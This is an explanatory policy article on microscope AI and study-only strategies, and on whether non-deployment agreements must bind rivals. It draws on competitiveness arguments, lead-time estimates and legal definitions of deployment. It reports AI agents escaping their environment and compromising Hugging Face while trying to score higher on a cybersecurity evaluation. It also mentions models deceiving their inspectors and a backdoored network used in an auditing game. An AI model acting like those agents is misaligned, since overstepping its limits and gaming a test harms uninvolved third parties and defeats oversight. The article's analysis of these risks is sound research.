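# Non-deployment agreements and study-only AI: must rivals also hold back?

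## What is a study-only strategy, and why does it matter what rivals do?

A study-only strategy is a plan to train powerful AI models to learn from them, and never to use them for work such as serving customers, writing software or controlling machines. The best-known version is microscope AI, which the AI researcher Chris Olah was discussing by 2019. A developer trains a model on a large body of data, examines what the model has learned, and gives the findings to people, who decide what to do with them.

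Supporters of a study-only strategy see it as a way to avoid the dangers of AI systems that act on their own. But most of the money and strategic advantage in AI come from using the models. A company or government that only studied its models would give these up, while its competitors would not unless something stopped them.

### Models, weights and inference

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from data and can then do many different tasks, such as summarising a text or writing computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, explains how these models work. A model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model works through a very large number of examples, and when it makes mistakes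 an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Inference has also become a source of capability. According to the same report, recent improvements have come increasingly from refinements made after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger. A developer that trained a model and then barely ran it would therefore leave some of the model's ability unused.

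Inference and deployment are different things. Researchers who study a model usually have to run it too, feeding it inputs and recording what happens inside. Deployment here means putting a model to work for any purpose other than studying it, whether for paying customers or inside the company that trained it. (Drawing that line precisely enough for a treaty is harder than it sounds.)

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses this definition and deliberately sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Lawmakers and treaty drafters tend to want a numerical threshold, usually the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

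Engineers don't write a model's weights by hand, so people can have the weights without knowing what they encode. Interpretability research tries to find out by examining the model's internal workings. A study-only strategy depends entirely on this research, and the field is immature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risk.

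### How microscope AI would work

Most of what has been published about the proposal comes from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He first described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a blog post he wrote after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger said the post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and Olah accepted it as broadly accurate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a procedure and compared it with ten others.

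The procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer trains a predictive model on whatever data people want to understand. Such a model learns, for example, to guess the next word of a text, and it gets good at guessing by picking up regularities in the data.
2. Meanwhile researchers inspect the model's insides to verify that it is not performing optimisation, which roughly means searching through possible actions for those that best serve some goal. If they find a search of that kind, they halt.
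3. With the same tools, the researchers work out what the model has learned about the data.
4. People use that knowledge to make better decisions.

Olah used Google Translate as an example. To translate well, the model behind it must have learned a great deal about how languages work, but users see only the translated sentence. The microscope version would be an interface that let people read the linguistic knowledge inside the model. Its value would come from that knowledge, and the translations would not matter. Olah had earlier compared this kind of work to using a telescope, in which people learn a little about the instrument and a great deal about the stars.

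OpenAI's *Microscope* can be confused with a study-only strategy because of its name. It is a published collection of pictures showing what the neurons in eight image-recognition networks respond to. It is a research aid for interpretability, and releasing it did not commit anyone to a study-only strategy.

Hubinger doubted that a clean line exists between modelling the world and optimising within it, which complicates the checking step. A model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation is probably running some kind of search. Even if the line exists, the tools have to detect the search before the model begins to deceive the people inspecting it. The safety of microscope AI therefore depends on tools that nobody has yet, and a developer who trains a very capable model only to study it still takes some risk.

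The read-out step is also difficult because there is so much to read. Olah hoped to do something like running a compiler backwards, turning a neural network into code a person could follow. He conceded that the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. His team found, for example, that image-recognition networks tend to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two, and a large model contains a great many details that small. Olah also conjectured that the concepts inside models would become clearer as the models approached human ability, then increasingly alien past that point. If he was right, a model used as a microscope would become harder to read just as it began to show people things they did not know.

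*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a study of how well current language models can read and write weights, concludes that interpretability methods produce far more material than anyone can read, and suggests giving the repetitive parts of the inspection to AI agents. That may well be the practical answer, but it means using one model to study another, and a non-deployment agreement would have to specify whether that is allowed.

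### Why competitiveness is the weak point

If all four steps succeed, the developer has a safe source of knowledge, while its competitors have AI systems that can act. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah mostly agrees with an essay by the writer Gwern, who argued that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only inform. But Olah replied that no law compels anyone to build agents, and that researchers seemed to have accepted agents as inevitable too quickly. He still considered microscopes unlikely to be competitive, and placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere, above all in auditing models for faults before release. He kept some hope that the machine-learning field would turn away from agents voluntarily. Hubinger added that a coalition with a strong lead over its nearest rival might be able to stay with microscopes for some time, which affects whether an agreement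 is needed at all.

Hubinger's 2020 paper made the worry more precise by dividing competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is about the cost of making the system, and whether a team with a reasonable lead could produce advanced AI this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system would meet the needs for which people would otherwise want advanced AI. A method might be cheap but produce a system few people want, or produce an excellent system at a cost no company in a race could afford.

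Hubinger was fairly optimistic about the training side of microscope AI. Predictive models were already doing well in 2020 (his example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model). That part of his judgement has held up, since today's leading language models are still first trained to predict text. He left open how many resources it would take to extract what the model had learned, and the evidence since then has been less encouraging about extraction than about prediction.

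Hubinger called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark" over the proposal. Microscope AI forgoes agents, so its competitiveness depends on whether better-informed people can do what agents would otherwise have done. They plainly cannot do some of this work. Hubinger mentioned tasks that need fine motor control, and tasks that involve so many low-level decisions that hiring a human for each would cost too much. Google Translate is an example of the second problem. A linguist with full access to the knowledge inside the model might become a much better linguist, but people would still have to translate every web page.

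He allowed an exception if people mainly want advanced AI for a small number of high-level decisions, such as those in a chief executive's work or AI research. Keeping a human in charge of each decision would then cost little, and improving that human's understanding might be enough. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who is easier to negotiate with. He also thought people might use what they learned from a microscope to safely build other systems that could do the work the microscope cannot.

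The exception looks smaller now than it did in 2020. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most of what they ask for is presumably cheap, high-volume help that study-only AI cannot give. AI research also fits the exception less neatly than Hubinger supposed. Choosing which experiment to run is a high-level decision, but much of the remaining work is programming, and several large technology companies say that AI now writes a substantial fraction of their code. A laboratory that only studied its models would have to write that code by hand or with older tools, while its rivals would not. The exception probably still holds for a government that wants advice on a few important decisions, or for a scientific institute that wants to know what a model has learned about proteins.

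The claim that rivals must also agree to hold back is an inference that neither Olah nor Hubinger stated. Hubinger's 2020 comparison expressly excluded worldwide coordination against building advanced AI. The argument is roughly that if a study-only developer gives up most of the benefits of its models, rivals who deploy theirs will gain money, influence and perhaps faster research at its expense. The developer will then come under pressure to abandon the strategy, or will keep to it and become less and less important. In either case, rivals will have deployed the kind of systems that the strategy was meant to avoid. An agreement that also binds rivals would remove the disadvantage.

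### A non-deployment agreement is not a training ban

A non-deployment agreement would let its parties train and study frontier models but not deploy them. Almost all the detailed proposals for international limits on AI would instead forbid the training.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models would stay in use. By their estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could presumably keep using R1. *Toward a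 Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold, either by restricting access to the necessary chips or through controls on the hardware.

A non-deployment agreement would come close to reversing these permissions.

| Activity | Training ban, as Scher and colleagues draft it | Non-deployment agreement |
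|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Studying the new model's internal workings | Does not arise, since nobody may train it | Allowed, and the purpose of the arrangement |
| Using the new model to write code or run a business | Does not arise | Forbidden |
| Using models that existed before the agreement | Allowed | Depends on which models the agreement covers |

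Unlike a training ban that works, a non-deployment agreement would leave several parties holding dangerous weights, and each would have to trust that the others were only studying them. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for stopping early. They argue that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments have to control inference as well as training, and that controls on inference would probably be more invasive.

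Existing law offers little to build on here. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI at the point of use, compares current rules that rely on computing thresholds, including the European Union's AI Act. All of them are based on training computation, and none attaches an obligation to inference. The study also gives a reason to distrust training totals as a measure of danger, since a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that compensates with more computation during use. This is a reason to monitor use whichever kind of agreement states prefer.

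A study-only developer has no interest in a training ban, since the ban would take away the models it wants to study. If the inference from Olah's and Hubinger's doubts is sound, the developer instead needs competing companies and states to refrain from deploying their models. The question is whether a study-only strategy can succeed without that restraint.

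## Does the strategy fail if one rival deploys?

Whether the strategy fails depends on which of three aims the study-only developer has, because a deploying rival affects each one differently.

- Survival: the developer stays solvent and keeps training models at the frontier.
- Influence: what the developer learns shapes how people use powerful AI.
- Protection: the world avoids the dangers of deployed AI systems.

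If one rival deploys a dangerous system, the strategy fails completely as protection, because everyone is exposed to that system however careful the study-only developer has been. General-purpose AI is already in wide use, so non-deployment can only protect people from systems more capable than today's, and one rival is enough to defeat that too. How bad the failure is depends on what the rival's system can do and how well the rival controls it.

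In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's lapse harmed a company that had no part in the test. A rule against deployment might have allowed the evaluation, since an evaluation is a kind of study. Microscope AI would avoid this sort of accident because its developer never gives the model tools to act with, but a looser study-only strategy, in which researchers run agents to see how they behave, would still risk it.

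It is less clear whether a study-only developer would survive a rival's deployment. It would go bankrupt only if it depended on selling the use of its models, which a state laboratory or a charity does not. It would fall behind the frontier only if deployment sped up the rival's progress, through revenue or quicker research. The developer might also earn money from what it learns. Hubinger thought that solving scientific problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But he was discussing a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics that people would ask for answers. A study-only developer would have the extra difficulty of extracting the answers from the model's internals.

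The developer's influence fails only if rivals ignore its findings, or if the findings come too late or do not apply to the rivals' models. A rival's deployment helps in one respect, because the findings can then be put to use.

### The argument that rivals must hold back too

The argument for an agreement draws mostly on Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Olah largely accepted. It is about tool AI, meaning systems that answer questions or make predictions while people take all the actions. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and the driver decides whether to follow it. Gwern gave two reasons why agents would beat such systems.

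A rival that deploys AI without human supervision may gain an advantage in speed and cost. Gwern relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process brings diminishing gains because the other parts take up more of the remaining time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading firm's decisions, perfect software can at most double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the human accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the human grows. Gwern saw this happen in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. Human players contributed a great deal at first, but from about 2007 more and more victories came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

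The other reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. It can also choose not to act and work as a tool. So with enough training, the best agent should at least match the best tool on any task and beat it wherever acting helps.

The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, explains in "Aren't AIs just tools?" that companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The economic argument applies even more strongly to microscope AI than to the tools Gwern had in mind, because the developer of a microscope AI does not even sell answers.

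The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. A study-only developer can train a model to predict text as well as any other developer can. But the recent gains that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to refinement after that training and to extra computation look more like what Gwern described.

Gwern concluded that relying on tool AI was a "highly unstable equilibrium". He did not propose an agreement, but his argument suggests that one would have to cover every capable supplier to change the outcome. If customers and armies prefer agents, one willing supplier can meet much of the demand, and everyone else's restraint achieves little. Gwern allowed that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought "the pressure will always be there". Parties to an agreement would feel that pressure too, which is why the payoffs from breaking the agreement matter so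 much.

People now make a similar argument about slowing AI development in general. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) said that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. In September 2026, Axios quoted the US Treasury as saying that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A study-only developer would keep training, but it would still lose much of what a pausing company loses, so the same worry applies.

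Rivals might also hold back without any agreement. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that countries adopted safety standards for medicines and aircraft out of self-interest, and coordinated internationally afterwards. He expects the same for AI if the United States and China each refuse to allow systems that nobody knows how to control. Under such standards, companies could not deploy artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level, until they had shown that it was safe, as with new drugs.

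If Tegmark is right, protection requires rivals to hold back but does not require a treaty first. However, his plan would do little to help the study-only developer survive. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with controllable tools, which he says include self-driving cars and today's military AI, so rivals would keep selling most of what they sell now. The plan also depends on each government believing that uncontrolled AI threatens its own country, no matter who builds it. The Treasury's position suggests that the American government was not acting on that belief in September 2026.

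### Can a lead take the place of an agreement?

The strong lead described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* could be a way around the problem if interpretability tools were very good. A coalition with this lead could use the time to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a strategic advantage that no rival could overcome. It would not need a treaty, inspectors or trust in its rivals, but it would have to finish before the lead ran out.

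How long a lead lasts depends on what the leader does with it. A lead here means the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present level. For illustration, suppose that capability doubles every four months.

If the leader is six months ahead and stops training to study its model, the rival draws level after six months and is six months ahead after a year. If capability doubles every four months, the rival's capability is then 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the leader's.

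If the leader keeps training at its old pace while the rival's deployed models make the rival's research 1.5 times as fast, the rival gains half a month on the leader every month. A six-month lead is then gone in 6 / (1.5 − 1) = 12 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (s − 1) months against a rival whose research runs s times as fast, regardless of the doubling time.

| Leader's starting lead | Leader stops training: position after one year | Leader keeps training, rival 1.2 times as fast: lead lasts | Rival 1.5 times as fast | Rival 2 times as fast |
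|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Rival 5.7 times ahead | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | Rival 2.8 times ahead | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | Leader still 8 times ahead | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |

These calculations favor the leader by ignoring revenue. A rival that sells its models can buy more chips with the proceeds, and the leader cannot. On the other hand, the calculations leave out that a developer that falls behind can learn from its competitors' papers and products, which makes it easier to stay close. The speed-up is also unlikely to stay constant, since it should grow as the rival's models improve.

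### How long are real leads?

No company seems to have a public lead of close to six months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on that index for about a year, and no later model has held it for much more than three months. Since February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been between models from the same company, so seven weeks is only a rough guide to the gap between companies.

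The field was just as crowded in the autumn of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come closer to the top than any Google model since February. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 12 models launched by four American companies between 7 October and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic then took first place from Google on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. A company that gave up deployment now would be in a situation close to the one in the first row of the table.

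The 2019 argument was about a coalition, however, and the leading American companies together do have a lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But the American companies compete with one another, so they would have to agree to use their joint lead for study, or their government would have to make them. The lead could therefore replace an agreement with China but not one among the American companies.

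Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, estimated a similar US lead. They wrote in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China made an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. The third row of the table gives a rough idea of what two years would be worth to a coalition that kept training. Its rivals would start with weaker models, so AI would probably help them less at first.

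Other estimates differ on whether the Chinese lag is shrinking or growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the leading Chinese models with published weights matched American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to nine months because of tighter American controls on advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

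According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese AI "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A percentage lead is a poor guide to how far behind a rival is in time, though. Late in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 38% on one Artificial Analysis index (65 to 47) and by 9% on another (368 to 337).

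*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity.

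How far open-weight models lag behind the leader matters because nobody can recall the copies once a model's weights are public. If open-weight releases continue at their current pace, a study-only leader has a few months before people outside any coalition can get systems as capable as its own.

Raschka also pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leader relying on its lead cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so it does not know how long that lead will last.

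### How much do deployed models speed up AI research?

The speed-up of 1.5 in the calculation was an assumption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence on the real figure, with internal measurements of how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for running models. OpenAI says humans remain central to the process.

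These success rates do not translate directly into research speed, because Amdahl's law applies to laboratories as well as trading firms. To make research 1.5 times as fast, AI would have to remove a third of the total time it takes, including the time people spend choosing experiments and waiting for results. So major AI companies are not necessarily doing research several times faster, even though AI now produces most of their code, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

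OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. We can roughly estimate a speed-up from these answers, though OpenAI did not. If 60% of the staff with agents do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But research needs chips as well as people, so the gain for the whole laboratory is smaller. Suppose agents multiply research output by s, and output is otherwise proportional to staff^a × compute^(1 − a), so doubling both staff and compute doubles output. Then the answer about staff implies s = (1/0.6)^a, and the answer about computing power implies s = (1/0.7)^(1 − a). The two agree when a is about 0.41, which gives a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

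This estimate is weak because it rests on employees' opinions about a hypothetical trade, and their employer makes the agents. It still suggests that 1.5 was somewhat high for late 2026. In the table, a six-month lead lasts 30 months at a speed-up of 1.2 but only 12 months at 1.5. The speed-up may not stay at 1.2 for long, though, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

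A rival gets this benefit from using its models internally, whether or not it ever releases them. A study-only developer could get some of it back by paying for a rival's coding agents. But then the developer's research would depend on the kind of deployment it set out to avoid, and the rival could cut off its access.

### What is the knowledge worth while others deploy?

A developer that has lost its lead may still know things that its rivals do not. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, most of the benefits Olah expected from interpretability do not depend on anyone giving up agents. Auditing, which he ranked highest, lets a company discard a faulty model and train another before deploying anything. Olah's team at OpenAI was measuring its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to find the alteration from the network's internal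 workings alone. The altered network might, for example, label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

Olah also hoped that engineers who understood their models could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and could correct how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. He thought that partial understanding might change what people expect of developers, and compared this to bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when it is missing. A study-only developer could provide that example for AI, and might do so more thoroughly than a company with a product to release.

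The benefit depends on rivals using the findings, and they are most likely to use the ones that improve their products. Olah accepted that his research would probably speed up AI progress. He thought the main question was whether designing models through understanding could beat automated design. If it could, AI would advance faster but people would also understand it better, and he was willing to bet that the better understanding was worth the faster progress. This bet is awkward for a study-only developer, because its findings would strengthen the deployed systems that it declined to build.

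Hubinger considered doing nothing safe in itself but unacceptable, because it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. A study-only developer that nobody listens to comes close to doing nothing. One whose audits led other companies to withdraw a dangerous model would meet his standard for proposals even if it had no customers and no lead over its rivals.

An outside institute might not need to train frontier models. Open-weight models are only three to six months behind on general ability, so the institute can already examine systems close to the frontier without paying for a training run. Training its own models would give it access to newer abilities, and perhaps to faults that older models do not have. The institute would have to decide whether gaining those few months was worth the cost and the risk of holding dangerous weights.

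## What would a non-deployment agreement have to forbid?

The narrowest agreement would forbid companies from releasing new frontier models to the public. It would be easy to write, and outsiders could see whether a company was complying. But a company could still sell private access to banks, drug makers and other large customers, and keep much of the revenue.

Banning private access as well would close that gap, provided the ban also covered access that isn't paid for with money. Otherwise a developer could give a business partner access to its model in return for data or computer chips.

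An agreement would need a stricter rule for releasing weights than for selling access, because a developer can withdraw access but cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall into a few other categories. A non-deployment agreement that copied this exemption would permit releases that nobody can undo. An agreement would also have to require developers to guard their weights, since a thief could put a model to work even if the developer had never released it.

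These rules all concern a developer's dealings with outsiders. The agreement's definition of deployment determines whether it also covers what the developer does in its own laboratory.

### Does a developer's own use count as deployment?

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model safety law enacted in September 2025, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" to run, alter, copy or build into other software, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Sharing the model with a third party mainly for help developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment.

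This definition covers public release, paid access and the transfer of weights. The exception would suit a study-only strategy, because it would let an outside interpretability team examine the model. But the definition does not cover a developer's own use of the model, however many copies it runs, because no third party receives the model. The law also does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company counts.

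California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A developer that meets these assessment and reporting duties may still run an unreleased model at full scale in its own laboratory.

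The AI Act comes closer to covering internal use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system to someone else for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "own use" seem to describe a company that builds a system and then uses it. But the definition mentions only AI systems, which combine a model with the software that lets it do things, and not general-purpose models by themselves.

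It is still unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides. The argument for coverage is that a model can do little in a laboratory until engineers connect it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. A developer that uses the system has then arguably put it into service. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) adds that a developer's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system, so the rules for general-purpose models would also apply.

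The same recital supports the opposite view. It lifts those rules for models that developers use for "purely internal processes", as long as the processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could claim this exemption for a model that does its research. A regulator could answer that research on the next product is essential to providing that product.

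A company that uses its model only in California comes under the EU AI Act only if someone uses the output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that has an AI system do research abroad and then shares the results with its European staff.

Neither the AI Act nor California's law was written to keep frontier models out of use. Even on its widest reading, the AI Act would impose duties on most internal uses without banning them. A treaty that borrowed California's definition of deployment would not restrict internal use at all. The AI Act's phrase "own use" is a better starting point, if the treaty's drafters apply it to models as well as systems.

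### Can a research exemption draw the line?

A treaty that forbids developers from using their own AI systems has to make an exception for study. Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions that a treaty could copy. One covers AI systems and models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development that happens before a system goes on the market or into service.

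Pistillo reads the word "sole" in the first exemption as ruling out models with several purposes, so a general-purpose model that the company also intends to sell would not qualify. He also notes that the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. To distinguish them, he turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which exempts scientific research from some of its rules. In REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research aims to develop a product and can extend to a pilot plant or full production.

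Applied to AI, this test gives roughly the line that a study-only developer would want. Pistillo suggests that it would exempt training models for interpretability research and training "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Work to make AI more capable would count as product-oriented. But this reading is tentative, and Pistillo mentions that other authors have compared the Act with the EU's data protection law. That law's recitals interpret scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. On that interpretation, a company could argue that most of its laboratory's work is scientific research.

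The second exemption is weak in a different way, because it lets a developer test a model indefinitely. The Act limits this by not exempting tests in real-world conditions. A non-deployment agreement would need a similar limit, or a company could release a model to a million users as a trial.

### How much use would a ban on release miss?

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude, its family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

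All this work could continue under an agreement that adopted California's definition. If states had signed one in February 2026, internal research would have looked like a minor exception. Six months later, that exception would have covered about a quarter of the research at one of the leading companies.

The 26% is a rough figure. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. Models already on sale may also have done some of the work, and an agreement might let people keep using those. But developers often have better models in-house. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

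Developers can also use AI internally to improve their AI. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve improved the efficiency of its data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. An agreement that did not cover this kind of use would remove a study-only developer's disadvantage in sales but not in research.

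The treaty's wording therefore has to cover use as well as release. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a clause that could be adapted. It would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Miotti wanted to stop anyone from building such systems, so a non-deployment agreement would have to remove "development" and "possession", which study requires, and add an exception for using a model to study it.

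### Governments and armed forces

The states that signed the agreement would be tempted to exempt themselves. The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. If a non-deployment agreement had similar exceptions, each state could run its most capable models in its armed forces and intelligence services, and would suspect the others of doing the same. Miotti's phrase "civilian or military" would close this gap on paper.

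In security work, too, a test can easily turn into use. Suppose a government agency wants to know whether a new model can find flaws in widely used software. If the model succeeds, the agency has a list of real flaws, which it might report to the software's makers or keep for its own hackers. The test would be legitimate study, so the agreement would have to control what the agency did with the results.

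### Smaller models trained on the outputs

A developer could keep a frontier model unreleased and still sell much of what it can do by training a smaller model on the larger one's answers (distillation) and selling the smaller one.

Definitions based on training computation can miss a small model trained on a large model's answers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any computation later used to fine-tune or otherwise modify an earlier model. But training a small model from scratch on a large model's answers arguably doesn't modify the large one, and the small model's own total could be far below the threshold. The AI Act's research exemption would widen the gap, because it covers the "output" of a research model as well as the model itself.

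A non-deployment agreement would have to forbid deploying any model trained on a covered model's outputs. Taken literally, this rule would eventually cover almost every new model, because any writing samples that a study-only developer published would end up in other companies' training data. The rule would probably have to apply only to deliberate distillation, or to training on more than a certain quantity of outputs.

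### The test of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, and that OpenAI claims to have solved or made significant progress on hundreds of open problems.

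OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a formal version that a computer could check. If most of the rest hold up, the model did a lot of work that people would otherwise have had to do.

A ban on releasing models would not have stopped any of this. OpenAI would not have deployed the model under California's definition either, because mathematicians received papers but never had access to the model. Under the AI Act, the company could have called the exercise pre-release testing.

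The parties to an agreement that also forbade internal use would have to decide whether this counted as study. OpenAI has a reasonable case that it did. The Free Press Journal reports that the company expanded these evaluations after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. An unsolved problem makes a good test because the model is unlikely to have seen the answer in training. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier case, in May, when the company found a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model.

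But if the developer's stated purpose decides what counts as an evaluation, almost any job can be one. A company could test its model on the bugs in its own software and keep the repairs. A limit on computation would not catch this either. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If all 4,000 problems had taken that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or one session running non-stop for about 16 months. That is tiny for a company that serves millions of people, and would easily pass as laboratory scale.

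The alternative is to regulate what happens to the answers. A developer could run the model on any problem and report how well it did, but could not use or publish the solutions. Under this rule, OpenAI could have announced its model's score but would have had to keep the proofs secret. The rule is much harder to evade, but people would lose knowledge that in most cases seems harmless, and mathematicians could not check the claimed score.

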